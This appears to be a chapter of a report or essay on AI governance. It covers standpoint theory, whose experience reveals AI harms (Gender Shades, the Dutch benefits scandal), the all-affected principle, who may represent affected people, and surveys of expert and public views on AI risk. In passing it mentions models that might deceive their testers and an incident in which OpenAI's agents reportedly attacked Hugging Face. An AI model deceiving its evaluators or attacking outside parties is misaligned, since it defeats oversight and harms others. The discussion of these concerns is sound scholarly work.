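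In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how many American trials of AIDS drugs in the 1980s gave some participants a placebo and forbade participants to take other medicines. Researchers wanted a clean comparison, but participants were trying to stay alive. Some had their pills analysed to find out whether they were getting the drug, while others pooled their pills or secretly took forbidden treatments. Patients and activists knew that people were breaking the rules, and why, but the scientists who designed the rules had not asked how dying people would respond and thought the rules were rigorous.

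Activists from groups such as ACT UP taught themselves virology and statistics and argued that more humane trials would also produce more reliable data. Some statisticians agreed with them. By the early 1990s, activists sat on the committees that planned government-funded trials. Many of the leading treatment activists were white, middle-class gay men, which raised the question of whether they could speak for everyone with AIDS. Epstein's case suits standpoint theory better than the farmers' does, because these patients belonged to a group that faced contempt and needed years of study and organising to turn their experience into an argument that scientists had to answer.

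### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found that face-tracking software would not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She later worked with Timnit Gebru on an audit of three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested the programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by gender and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology, and counted the mistakes in each group:

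| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall, the programs were right between 88 and 94 percent of the time, so a developer who looked only at those averages would have missed the problem. Checking the results by gender or skin tone alone would have revealed part of it, but not how badly the programs did with darker-skinned women. The usual test photographs didn't help, because lighter-skinned people made up about 80 percent of one standard collection and 86 percent of another. Relying on such photographs is the kind of shared assumption Sandra Harding had in mind, since any number of laboratories could repeat a test on them and get the same reassuring result.

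The mask showed Buolamwini only that one program had failed on one face, which could have been a matter of lighting. It gave her a reason to ask who else the programs failed on, but she needed a new set of photographs and a careful method to measure the error rates. The builders had the skills and the money to do this themselves, and they could evidently reduce the errors once somebody had published them. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit for a 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 percent and IBM's to about 17 percent. Amazon's program, which the first audit hadn't covered, had an error rate of 31 percent for the same group.

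Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji are all Black women with technical training. So is Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist who learned that searches for her name brought up ads suggesting she had an arrest record. She then searched for more than 2,000 names and reported in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) that, on one of the two websites she tested, names associated with Black people were 25 percent more likely to bring up such ads. These researchers fit Patricia Hill Collins's description of an outsider within. Because they are both technical experts and members of affected communities, it is odd to ask which group discovered the problem. The examples here may be unrepresentative, though, because suspicions that came to nothing rarely become famous papers.

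### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, parents in the Netherlands told the tax authority that they had not committed fraud. Officials could demand a whole year's childcare benefit back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost their savings, and some lost their homes. The authorities took a long time to accept what the parents had said from the start:

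- In 2014 the tax authority stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. They objected, and the lawyer Eva González Pérez took up their cases.
- In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice.
- In August 2017 the National Ombudsman called the treatment of the Eindhoven families disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation.
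- In 2018 and 2019 journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, and two members of parliament, uncovered how far the problem had spread.
- In May 2020 the authority admitted that it had subjected some people to stricter checks because they had a second nationality.
- In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings under the title *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the following month.

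From 2013 the authority also used a program that scored applications for risk. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the program gave people without Dutch nationality higher scores, and that the officials who checked the highest-scoring applications received no explanation for the scores. The program was only part of the scandal, because human investigators had chosen the Eindhoven agency and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

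The parents knew that they were innocent and that officials had ignored their evidence. Officials were under political pressure to be tough after a gang used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits fraudulently, and they treated incomplete paperwork as a sign of guilt. Where officials trusted parents less because of the parents' nationality, the case fits Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice. But prejudice against parents can't explain why managers disregarded Palmen, who had legal training and worked for them. An institution can also ignore a warning because accepting it would be expensive and embarrassing.

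### Harms that victims cannot detect

The parents knew that something had gone wrong, but many people whom an AI system treats unfairly never find out. Suppose a lender's program wrongly refuses 12 percent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 6 percent in another. Everyone it refuses receives the same letter. Even if a hundred of them compared letters, they couldn't work out the two rates, because they wouldn't know how many people had applied or whom the lender had accepted. The lender has those records and could quickly calculate the difference. Builders and the companies that use their systems are much better placed than the victims to detect this kind of harm, if they choose to look.

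Standpoint theorists have an answer to part of this problem. Wylie's *What Knowers Know Well* (2011) discusses the women scientists at MIT whose report on discrimination became famous in 1999. Several senior women had each blamed their difficulties on personal circumstances. After they began comparing experiences, they asked the university for data, and a committee found differences between men and women in salary, laboratory space and other resources. The younger women mostly felt supported by the university, as the senior women had at their age. The group worked out together a pattern that its members had missed individually, which is what Hartsock meant by calling a standpoint an achievement.

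But the women at MIT worked in the same buildings and could persuade the university to collect figures. Job applicants rejected by a hiring program don't know one another and have no such influence. They may not have a word for what happened to them, a disadvantage that philosophers call *hermeneutical injustice*. In practice, finding these harms requires access to records through audits, the courts or a regulator, but people who have suffered from similar systems can still tell an auditor where to look.

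### Knowing that something is wrong and knowing why

Victims can be right about a harm but mistaken about its cause, or have no way to discover the cause. Standpoint theorists accept this. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan, who observes that oppression often includes being denied the education and information needed to explain it. Workers in a Mexican export factory, for example, know exactly how managers drive them to produce more, but may know much less about the movements of international capital that brought the factory from West Virginia and could take it to Indonesia.

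The cases support her view. Dutch parents could suspect that their nationality counted against them, but they couldn't see how the program scored it. Many Cumbrian farmers suspected that some of the radioactive caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex that had a serious fire in 1957. Officials insisted that the mixture of isotopes pointed to Chernobyl, but later accepted that roughly half of the caesium had other sources, including the 1957 fire and old weapons tests. The farmers were right to question the official explanation, but only laboratory measurements could show where the caesium came from.

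Experience is an even poorer guide to whether a remedy works. AIDS activists had campaigned for faster access to drugs, including AZT. In 1993 the European Concorde trial reported that people without symptoms who started AZT early lived no longer than those who waited. No patient could have learned this from their own experience, because one person can't compare the results of starting early and waiting. Some activists then began asking for larger and more rigorous trials.

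Sandra Harding's distinction between questions and solutions fits these examples well, but it also limits what affected people can claim from experience alone. When a claimant says that a program has wrongly stopped her payments, others should presume that she may be right and investigate. If she blames biased training data, she is offering a hypothesis, and an engineer who inspects the program may find that the cause was a typing error in an official's spreadsheet.

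### Dangers that nobody has experienced

Nobody has lived through human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, so there are no victims to consult. Being poor or facing discrimination gives a person no special insight into whether a model will deceive its testers. Harding (1995), in *Strong objectivity*, concedes that standpoint approaches have limitations, and for this purpose they are severe. Builders have not experienced such a catastrophe either, but they can watch how models behave in tests, which provides some evidence about one part of the danger.

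A standpoint theorist can reply that many parts of a possible catastrophe have already happened to somebody. People who have lived through long power cuts know which neighbours go without medicine first. People under heavy police surveillance may notice new uses of it before a ministry does. If Atoosa Kasirzadeh is right that a collapse could build up from smaller harms, reports from such people would be early warnings. The reports would be far less useful against a sudden disaster that began inside a company's computers.

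The people an AI system harms may notice the harm before its builders do, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face is not an oppressed group, so the example supports only the modest claim that people in different positions receive different evidence. This also applies within AI companies, where a junior tester or contractor sees failures that never reach the chief executive and has less power to make anyone act on them.

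## Who counts as affected, and who may speak for them?

Even if a benefit claimant has nothing new to tell a program's designers, she can still object that strangers decided a large part of her life without asking her.

Political theorists often defend objections like hers with the *all-affected principle*, the claim that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) illustrates it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas tries to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. This gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. One country sends soldiers to stop him, because its people have no vote in the United States and no other way to protect themselves. An AI company that trains a model capable of attacking foreign power grids is in much the same position as the billionaire.

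Some versions of the principle cover only governments, but Fung and Gray report that many theorists now extend it to companies and philanthropists, who make many of the decisions about AI risk. People can have a say without a vote, through a right to speak at a hearing, a union that bargains with their employer, or a legal duty on decision-makers to examine how their choices will affect people. A law that made a benefits agency check how often its program wrongs each group of claimants would give those claimants a little influence, even if none of them spoke to an official.

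### Where does the circle of affected people end?

Most modern writers start from the American political scientist Robert Dahl's formulation of the all-affected principle, which he thought was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find. He also saw that it could extend voting rights across borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

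The philosopher Robert Goodin took the idea much further in 2007. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains his argument, which can be applied to the regulator who has money for one new team. The team could police benefits software, which would help claimants, or inspect advanced models, which would help people who would otherwise have died in a disaster. If only the people whom the decision actually affects may take part in it, nobody can tell who they are until the regulator has decided. To avoid this, the regulator has to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But it could also spend the money on flood defences or vaccines, or return it to taxpayers, so there is no obvious limit to the options or to the people they could affect. Goodin accepted that an ideal system would let almost every living person vote on almost every decision, wherever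 in the world it was made. He admitted that this was impractical and suggested looking for arrangements that come as close to it as possible.

Lagerspetz considers Goodin's reading the only coherent one, and so thinks the principle fails at its main purpose. Theorists wanted it to show where to draw the boundary around a group of decision-makers, but Goodin's ideal world has no boundaries. The principle doesn't identify the next best arrangement either. If the whole world can't vote on a city's benefits program, it doesn't follow that the country should, because the reasons for excluding the world may also apply to the country.

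Including too many people can also hurt those with most at stake. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people but is also open to the votes of a million unaffected people. Goodin had replied that the million would have no reason to prefer either side, so their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz answers that people often vote from prejudice or from mistaken ideas about their own interests. The Dutch childcare scandal supports him. Most Dutch voters had nothing to gain from harsh treatment of the accused parents, but political pressure to be tough on fraud was one reason for it, and a referendum might well have made things worse.

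Several theorists have tried to narrow the principle. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle*, would include people whose essential interests in developing and governing themselves are affected. Losing the income one lives on would surely qualify, but mild annoyance at a chatbot would not. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, argues that neighbours traditionally voted together because they affected one another often, deeply, in many ways and with near certainty. He thinks that distant strangers whom people now affect in the same way should have a vote too.

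A rival rule, the *all-subjected principle*, gives a say to everyone whom a law binds. Lagerspetz traces it to the French Revolution, when Olympe de Gouges argued that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The principle is easier to apply because a government knows who its subjects are, but it would exclude most people outside the United States who are affected by American decisions about AI. Goodin points out, however, that states increasingly write criminal laws that bind foreigners abroad.

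### Ten thousand claimants or eight billion people

When a benefits system is biased, the agency has the names and addresses of the people affected, so it can notify them, invite some of them to a meeting and repay them afterwards. Some cases will be doubtful, such as those of people who never applied because they had heard what happened to others, but the principle gives clear guidance here.

An AI catastrophe would affect everyone alive. A gig worker and an engineer could both die in it, so neither can claim a larger say on the ground of being affected. For this kind of risk, the principle that affected people should have a say supports giving authority to the whole public of every country, rather than rule by experts or special authority for disadvantaged communities.

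There is also the question of how much influence each person should have. Suppose that wrongful decisions cost each of 10,000 claimants £9,000, and that repairing the program would cost each of 30 million taxpayers £3. If everyone has one vote, the taxpayers outnumber the claimants 3,000 to one. If votes are proportional to what each person stands to lose, a claimant's vote counts 3,000 times as much as a taxpayer's, and the two sides tie because each stands to lose £90 million in total. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare proportional voting with a scheme that Goodin proposed with Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone has the same total voting power and chooses how to spread it over different decisions, so claimants could save theirs for the benefits program.

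Weighting votes by stake could give an enormous say to an investor who expects to make a billion dollars from releasing a model, because their financial stake is so large. Dahl had a similar worry about giving more say to people who pay more tax. Lagerspetz thinks that only harms can create a right to take part, which would exclude hopes of profit. But somebody must then define harm, and the people in this dispute already disagree about that. The problem mostly disappears when a decision might lead to human extinction. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference that the decision could make to them. By that measure, nearly everyone would have the rest of their life at stake, so weighted votes would be close to equal.

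### People who have not been born

*Longtermists*, who give great moral weight to the distant future, point out that a catastrophe would also affect future generations. The all-affected principle then seems to demand the impossible, since people who don't yet exist can't take part in today's decisions. Some philosophers have proposed reserving seats in parliament for representatives of future generations. Tännsjö thinks these members would not represent future people in any ordinary sense, because future people could never hold them responsible. He adds that including only some of the affected people may create a bias in favour of those included, so it might even be better to include no affected people at all.

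He avoids the problem by denying that large political decisions affect people in the distant future. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that after about three centuries, a community might contain nobody who would have been born under a different policy. A woman living in 2400 might have a life worth living but suffer from nuclear waste that people buried carelessly today. She couldn't say that careful disposal would have been better for her, because she would then never have existed, and if humanity went extinct, there would be no future people to complain.

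Tännsjö believes that burying waste carelessly is wrong, but that the explanation must come from a moral theory in which an act can be wrong without making any particular person worse off. One such theory is total utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Many readers will find this a strange way to talk about poisoned ground. They could say instead that we harm people by bringing them into existence in bad conditions. On this looser definition of harm, the survivors' descendants in a ruined world would be victims, but people whom extinction prevented from existing would not, because there would be no such people.

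A longtermist who argues for trillions of possible lives is therefore offering living people a moral view that they can weigh like any other. For such questions, Tännsjö recommends treating democracy as a way to find the right answer, citing a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If each voter is 60 percent likely to be right and decides independently, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each voter is only 40 percent likely to be right, the majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time. Nobody knows whether voters are more likely to be right or wrong about what we owe to people a thousand years from now.

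Lagerspetz reaches a compatible conclusion with a different argument. People take part in politics through representatives only if they can authorise those representatives, and the unborn can't. A parliament may still appoint someone to argue for the interests of future people, and its decisions may be better as a result, but the appointment doesn't fulfil a right of the unborn to take part. Much of the argument about AI doesn't depend on representing the unborn. Someone who fears a catastrophe within 20 years can appeal to the interests of today's schoolchildren.

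### What makes someone a representative?

People mean several different things when they call someone a representative. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated them in *The Concept of Representation* (1967):

- *Formal* representation depends on rules. People authorise someone in advance, for example by voting, or can hold that person to account afterwards.
- *Descriptive* representation depends on likeness. A former claimant resembles other claimants in a way that a minister usually does not.
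- *Symbolic* representation depends on what people feel about a person or thing that stands for them, such as a monarch or a flag.
- *Substantive* representation means acting in people's interests and responding to their wishes.

One person can provide some of these without the others. For example, a barrister who has never been poor may argue hard for a claimant, and a former claimant on an advisory board may never reply to letters.

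Campaigners who want affected people included in decisions are usually asking for descriptive representation. *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (Mansbridge, 1999) gives this qualified support. Mansbridge thinks shared experience improves discussion when a group mistrusts those in power, or when its interests are *uncrystallised*, meaning that politicians haven't yet taken clear positions on them. In 1993, for example, Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black US senator, persuaded the Senate not to renew a patent on an emblem that included the Confederate flag. Most of her colleagues had seen nothing wrong with it until she spoke. Mansbridge adds that where a society has long kept a group out of power, having members of that group in office shows that they are able to rule and strengthens the group's attachment to the political system.

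Her conditions fit the benefits case well. Claimants whom the state has accused of fraud have good reason to mistrust its officials, and few parties have a policy on risk scores. The conditions fit catastrophic risk less well, though interests may be just as unsettled there. A representative's background could help in deciding whose hospitals should get generators first, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone judge whether a model can deceive its testers.

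Most people who speak for others about AI were neither elected nor formally selected. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that representation is better understood as a claim that someone makes, which can succeed or fail, than as a fact that elections create. The singer Bono, for example, once said that he represented many people in Africa who had no voice, and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. In *Making Representations*, a later summary of his view, Saward adds that it is up to the people someone claims to represent, not political theorists, to accept or reject the claim. So an activist may legitimately speak for gig workers without an election, provided they hear what she says and are free to disown her.

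Audiences can also make someone a representative by treating them as one. The examples in Salkin's *Speaking for Others* range from Martin Luther King Jr. to a neighbour at a city council meeting. This can happen to a person who never wanted the role. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* mentions the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom audiences go on treating as a group's voice even though they and the group both deny it. An AI company that asks its one Somali engineer what Somalis think of its product is mistakenly treating one person as the group's representative.

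In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff describes a danger in speaking for people with less power. Listeners give a professor's words more weight than those of the people she describes, so even a sympathetic account can replace their own. Some feminists concluded that they should speak only for themselves. Alcoff rejects this as a general rule, because silence can leave the powerful unopposed and nobody's words affect only the speaker. She wants speakers to examine why they want to speak, how their position changes what listeners hear, whether they are open to criticism, and what their words bring about.

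### Who could dismiss the spokespeople?

In 2023, Timnit Gebru and her co-authors answered the pause letter, which was written on behalf of civilisation, with a statement on behalf of workers, artists and immigrants. Both texts came from non-profit organisations, and the people they were meant to represent had not elected anyone at either. The Trades Union Congress had a better claim to represent people when it complained about the guest list at Bletchley, because members of British unions elect their general secretaries and can vote them out. But most British workers don't belong to a union, and the TUC also wrote on behalf of people refused loans, who have no similar organisation.

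Campaigners for living people can find out whether those people agree with them. A researcher who says that content moderators want stricter limits on their exposure to violent material can ask a few hundred moderators, and moderators can write to the newspapers if she gets it wrong. This makes her claim more legitimate than a longtermist's in Saward's terms, but it also gives her less excuse for not asking. Longtermists cannot consult unborn people or be contradicted by them, so a lack of complaints is no evidence that future people would agree.

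Concern for future people is legitimate even though they can't dismiss those who speak for them. Children can't dismiss their guardians either, and societies still want someone to argue for children. But a court appoints a guardian and can remove a bad one, whereas nobody appointed the philosophers and donors who argue for future people. These philosophers and donors are best treated as advocates whose reasons may be good or bad, and they should get no extra votes for the number of people they say they speak for.

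### Who gets into the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has a different complaint about spokespeople, which applies even when they belong to the group they speak for. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, he describes a white journalist who offered him a story she had given up on because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Her motives were good, he says, but he had no experience of the poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. He was a professor and the son of skilled immigrants from Nigeria. If he had grown up there, he writes, the two of them probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

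Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to *deference*, the habit of handing authority to whichever member of a disadvantaged group is present. Schools, immigration laws and employers filter who reaches a meeting, and those who get there differ from the rest of their group in the ways that got them through. About 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while by his figures 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. An audience that defers to someone from the first group learns little about the second. Deference also favours what he calls *elite capture*, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources.

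The UK government invited critics of AI to the Bletchley summit, but they came from research institutes and established campaigns. No organisation of benefit claimants was on the guest list, and a claimant with two jobs would have struggled to attend even if invited.

Táíwò would rather build new institutions than change who sits in existing ones. After Flint, Michigan, changed its water supply in 2014, residents noticed that their tap water was discoloured and smelled. State officials insisted that it was safe, and left two contaminated samples out of a report on lead. Residents handed out sampling kits to their neighbours, worked with scientists who had laboratories, and proved the officials wrong. The state later moved towards a $600 million settlement. By Táíwò's account, the residents needed the lead removed from their water, not praise for their perspective, and their alliance with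 the scientists gave them evidence that officials couldn't ignore. People who suspect that a benefits program is biased could work with computer scientists in the same way, though they would need the agency's records, which are harder to get than water samples.

Táíwò himself concedes in his essay that deference is often better than what came before, and that the person deferred to may well know more than the others in the room. Deference may also be the best anyone can do when the meeting is tomorrow and the guest list is fixed. And a privileged member of a group can still help the rest of it. Joy Buolamwini, for example, needed MIT's resources to measure how badly commercial software performed on darker-skinned women, most of whom would never study there.

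Defenders of descriptive representation can also choose representatives more carefully. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge agrees that the best person to represent a group depends on the context. She had already asked in *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015) when class should count as well as race or sex. She concedes that voters may come to look at legislators' backgrounds instead of their ability and desire to pass good laws. Still, if the problem is that spokespeople are too well off, a panel on fraud detection can reserve places for people who live on benefits and pay them for their time. This answers the complaint about who is present, but the panel may still be unable to get anything changed.

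### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Researchers who study existential risk claim to be concerned with all of humanity, but two of them have accused their own field of not representing it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) call the study of global catastrophes vital but argue that existing methods aren't yet fit for purpose and might increase the danger. They object most to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits through technology.

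Cremer and Kemp base their argument on how this approach defines existential risk. According to their 2024 version, it defines the risk by the loss of a vast amount of future value rather than by human extinction. Under this definition, humanity could suffer an existential catastrophe by living peacefully on Earth for a million years without ever settling other planets. Most people would not call that a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp conclude that a small group with unusual values should not decide on everyone's behalf what counts as the worst outcome, or which risks are worth taking to avoid it.

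At the 2023 Stanford meeting on sociotechnical safety, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described the AI safety community's ties to longtermism and to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, reports her view that these shared beliefs had helped the community grow and spread its ideas very effectively. Such uniformity may also leave outsiders unheard.

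An obvious reply to Cremer and Kemp is that people don't need unusual values to oppose human extinction. Christians, socialists and people who have never thought about the distant future all want their children to live. This is a good defence of work on preventing extinction, and it explains why such varied people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. It is a much weaker defence of the broader definition of existential risk, under which failing to fulfil humanity's potential is as bad as dying out. People who oppose extinction can also disagree about how much poverty or surveillance to accept for a slightly lower chance of it.

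Philanthropists have a more practical objection. Some support projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few will succeed spectacularly, and they look for causes that everyone else has neglected. A majority vote would tend to favor familiar causes, so work on AI catastrophe might never have started if the public had controlled the money. This objection is somewhat persuasive for small, early grants, but less so once a donor pays for much of a field and its researchers advise governments, because the donor's choices then affect people who never agreed to them. A donor could test how much public control would change its grants by having its own staff brief a randomly chosen group of citizens, then asking the group to divide the same budget.

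Longtermists can also reply that if future people count, everyone alive today is an unrepresentative minority too, and a democratic vote of the living would ignore most of the people with an interest in the result. But this at best shows that present voters should take the future into account. It doesn't give longtermists a better claim than anyone else to say what future people would want, and people in 2400 may not like transhumanism any more than most people do now.

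### Speaking from outside North America and Europe

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives to suffer environmental damage from English-language models. It was a good question, but researchers in the United States asked it. Maldivians might share that concern, or they might care more about getting a decent model in Dhivehi. By Saward's standard, the claim to speak for them is unsettled until they have had a chance to respond to it.

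Upreti and Patra spoke for themselves in an article they published from India in March 2026. They wrote in its title that society "bears AI risks" and "must have a say in AI governance". They asked for communities to audit the systems themselves, not for rich countries to show more concern for poor ones. At the Stanford meeting, Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that only fully global participation can make AI safer, and drew attention to the international supply chains behind the hardware. Her argument counts the people who help make that hardware as affected before anyone has trained a model.

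Governments usually represent their people internationally. India, Kenya and Nigeria all signed the Bletchley Declaration, and voters in a democracy can remove a government that represents them badly. But Táíwò's complaint also applies to a delegation from a capital city. A Nigerian official with a doctorate may know no more than a British one about how a lending app treats a market trader in Kano. The local audits that Upreti and Patra want would get closer to the trader's experience, but somebody would still have to decide which traders to ask.

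## Do experts, the public and disadvantaged groups rank AI risks differently?

Researchers have surveyed ordinary Americans, people who build or study AI, and specialists in its risks, and the groups disagree a good deal. In one survey, AI practitioners chose fairness as a priority more often than the public did. In another, the public was more likely than AI experts to expect major harm to humans. One would expect the opposite from the dispute over representation, with technical people fearing catastrophe and everyone else worrying about bias.

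### What practitioners and the public value

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked whether people who work on AI agree with everyone else about what makes a system responsible. They recruited three groups in the United States:

- 743 people selected to match the census by gender, age, race, region and household income;
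- 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online, such as labelling the data that companies use to train AI;
- 175 AI practitioners, most of whom answered an open call on Twitter, while 19 came from mailing lists at a large technology company.

The researchers then removed everyone who had failed more than one attention check, which left 516 members of the public, 607 crowdworkers and 140 practitioners. The public sample shrank by almost a third, so it may no longer have matched the census closely.

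Each participant did three tasks. They first chose the five most important values for AI from a list of 12, which came mainly from published ethics guidelines. They then rated how important particular values were in specific situations, such as a bank predicting who will repay a loan, a clinic predicting who has a disease, or a streaming company recommending films. Finally, they decided which of two values developers should put first if they couldn't satisfy both, for example when treating everyone equally would make a program's predictions less accurate.

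In the first task, 76 percent of the public chose safety as one of their five values, and more than 60 percent chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. In the second task, however, practitioners rated most values, including fairness, as less important than the public did. The differences were modest. After adjusting for the situation and personal characteristics, Jakesch and colleagues found that practitioners' ratings were at most 0.10 lower, on a scale where most values scored around 0.8.

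Practitioners chose fairness more often but rated it lower, which is possible because the two tasks measure different things. Choosing fairness in the first task used one of five places, while participants in the second could call every value extremely important. The first kind of answer is more useful to a regulator who can fund only one team.

All three groups preferred safety to both autonomy and transparency, and most people put privacy ahead of both performance and fairness. The groups disagreed most about fairness and performance, with the public split almost evenly between the two and practitioners leaning towards fairness. Participants tended to favour performance for medical diagnosis and film recommendations but fairness for loans and advertising, so these results don't show that the public ranks fairness high or low for AI in general.

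### Race, politics and experience of discrimination

Women and Black respondents rated most of the values higher than other respondents did. Women made up 40 percent of the practitioners and 52 percent of the public sample, and Black people made up 2.2 percent of the practitioners and 15 percent of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these differences explain about 15 percent of the gap between the practitioners' ratings and the public's higher ones. If they are right, a more diverse workforce would close only a small part of the gap. The practitioner sample included only three or four Black people, too few to show what Black practitioners think.

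Political views made more difference to opinions about fairness. Liberals were 10 percent more likely than conservatives to choose fairness as one of their five values, and 15.5 percent more likely to put it ahead of performance. About half of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with about a quarter of the public, which explains roughly 27 percent of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness.

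People who reported experiencing discrimination rated fairness no more important than other people did, and were no more likely to prefer it to performance. They were more likely to prefer fairness to privacy, so their experience may have had some influence.

These results don't seriously challenge standpoint theory, which Jakesch and colleagues used to design the survey, because an online questionnaire can't identify who has achieved a standpoint. Participants also reported what they valued rather than what they knew. A man wrongly rejected by a bank's program may understand its faults better than the bank does and still care most about his privacy.

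Group membership was a poor guide to a person's views. The situation and the participant's sample, race, gender, age, education, politics and experience together explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in ratings, so most of the disagreement was among people in the same categories.

The practitioners in this survey may not be typical of builders either, because an open call on Twitter for a study of responsible AI could easily attract people who already care about fairness. Most of the public chose safety, but we can't infer their attitude to catastrophic risk from that. Participants read that a safe system performs reliably and that its developers try to prevent physical, emotional and psychological harm, which describes a dependable diagnostic program at least as well as a defence against superintelligence.

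### AI experts and the American public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares experts with the public on a larger scale and covers harms as well as hopes. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. They weighted the public's answers to match the adult population. They couldn't do this for the experts because there are no definitive figures on who AI experts are, so the expert results represent only those who replied.

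The experts were authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences, on subjects from technical research and business to ethics and social science. They therefore included both people who build AI and people who study its effects, and they didn't need to know anything about catastrophic risk to take part.

| Opinion | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
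| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% |

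Experts and the public were equally concerned about bias, which is evidence against the idea that technical people ignore it. They disagreed most about work and about AI's overall effect. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about some jobs, however. About 62 percent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public, and experts were also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers.

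Experts were more likely than the public to think major harm unlikely, the reverse of what people usually assume. Almost half of the experts thought so, compared with only 18 percent of the public. But "major harm to humans" is a vague phrase, and respondents might have imagined extinction, mass unemployment or a series of fatal accidents. The answers show that fear of serious harm is common outside the AI industry, but not how many people believe AI could wipe out humanity.

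### Differences among the experts

Among experts, 63 percent of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of women. The gap among the public was much smaller, at 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women. Female experts were also far more worried than male experts about bias, the misuse of personal data and inaccurate information.

Who sits on an expert panel can therefore affect its conclusions. If half of the experts had been women, and each sex had answered as it did in the survey, about 50 percent of the experts would have expected AI to be good for the country instead of 56 percent. That is still far above the public's 17 percent, so a gender-balanced panel would not have been a substitute for asking the public.

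Experts' views also differed by employer. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. Still, most experts shared the public's wish for tighter control. About six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

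In the chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, the Pew researchers also report whose views people think AI designers take into account:

| Designers take the views of this group into account at least somewhat well | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 42% |
| Women | 44% | 27% |
| White adults | 73% | 40% |
| Asian adults | 50% | 25% |
| Black adults | 27% | 19% |
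| Hispanic adults | 25% | 17% |

The experts' answers support the complaint that AI design reflects some people's experience better than others'. Among female experts, 27 percent thought that designers take women's views into account, compared with 50 percent of male experts. But these answers are impressions of what happens inside companies rather than direct observations, and about four in ten members of the public said they weren't sure.

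McClain and colleagues couldn't tell whether Black or Hispanic experts held different views, because too few replied to be analyzed separately. They conducted 30 longer interviews partly to hear from a wider range of people. One Hispanic expert said there were no African Americans in the expert's department and that the same kind of people kept getting a seat at the table. Interviews can explain a complaint in detail but can't show how many experts share it.

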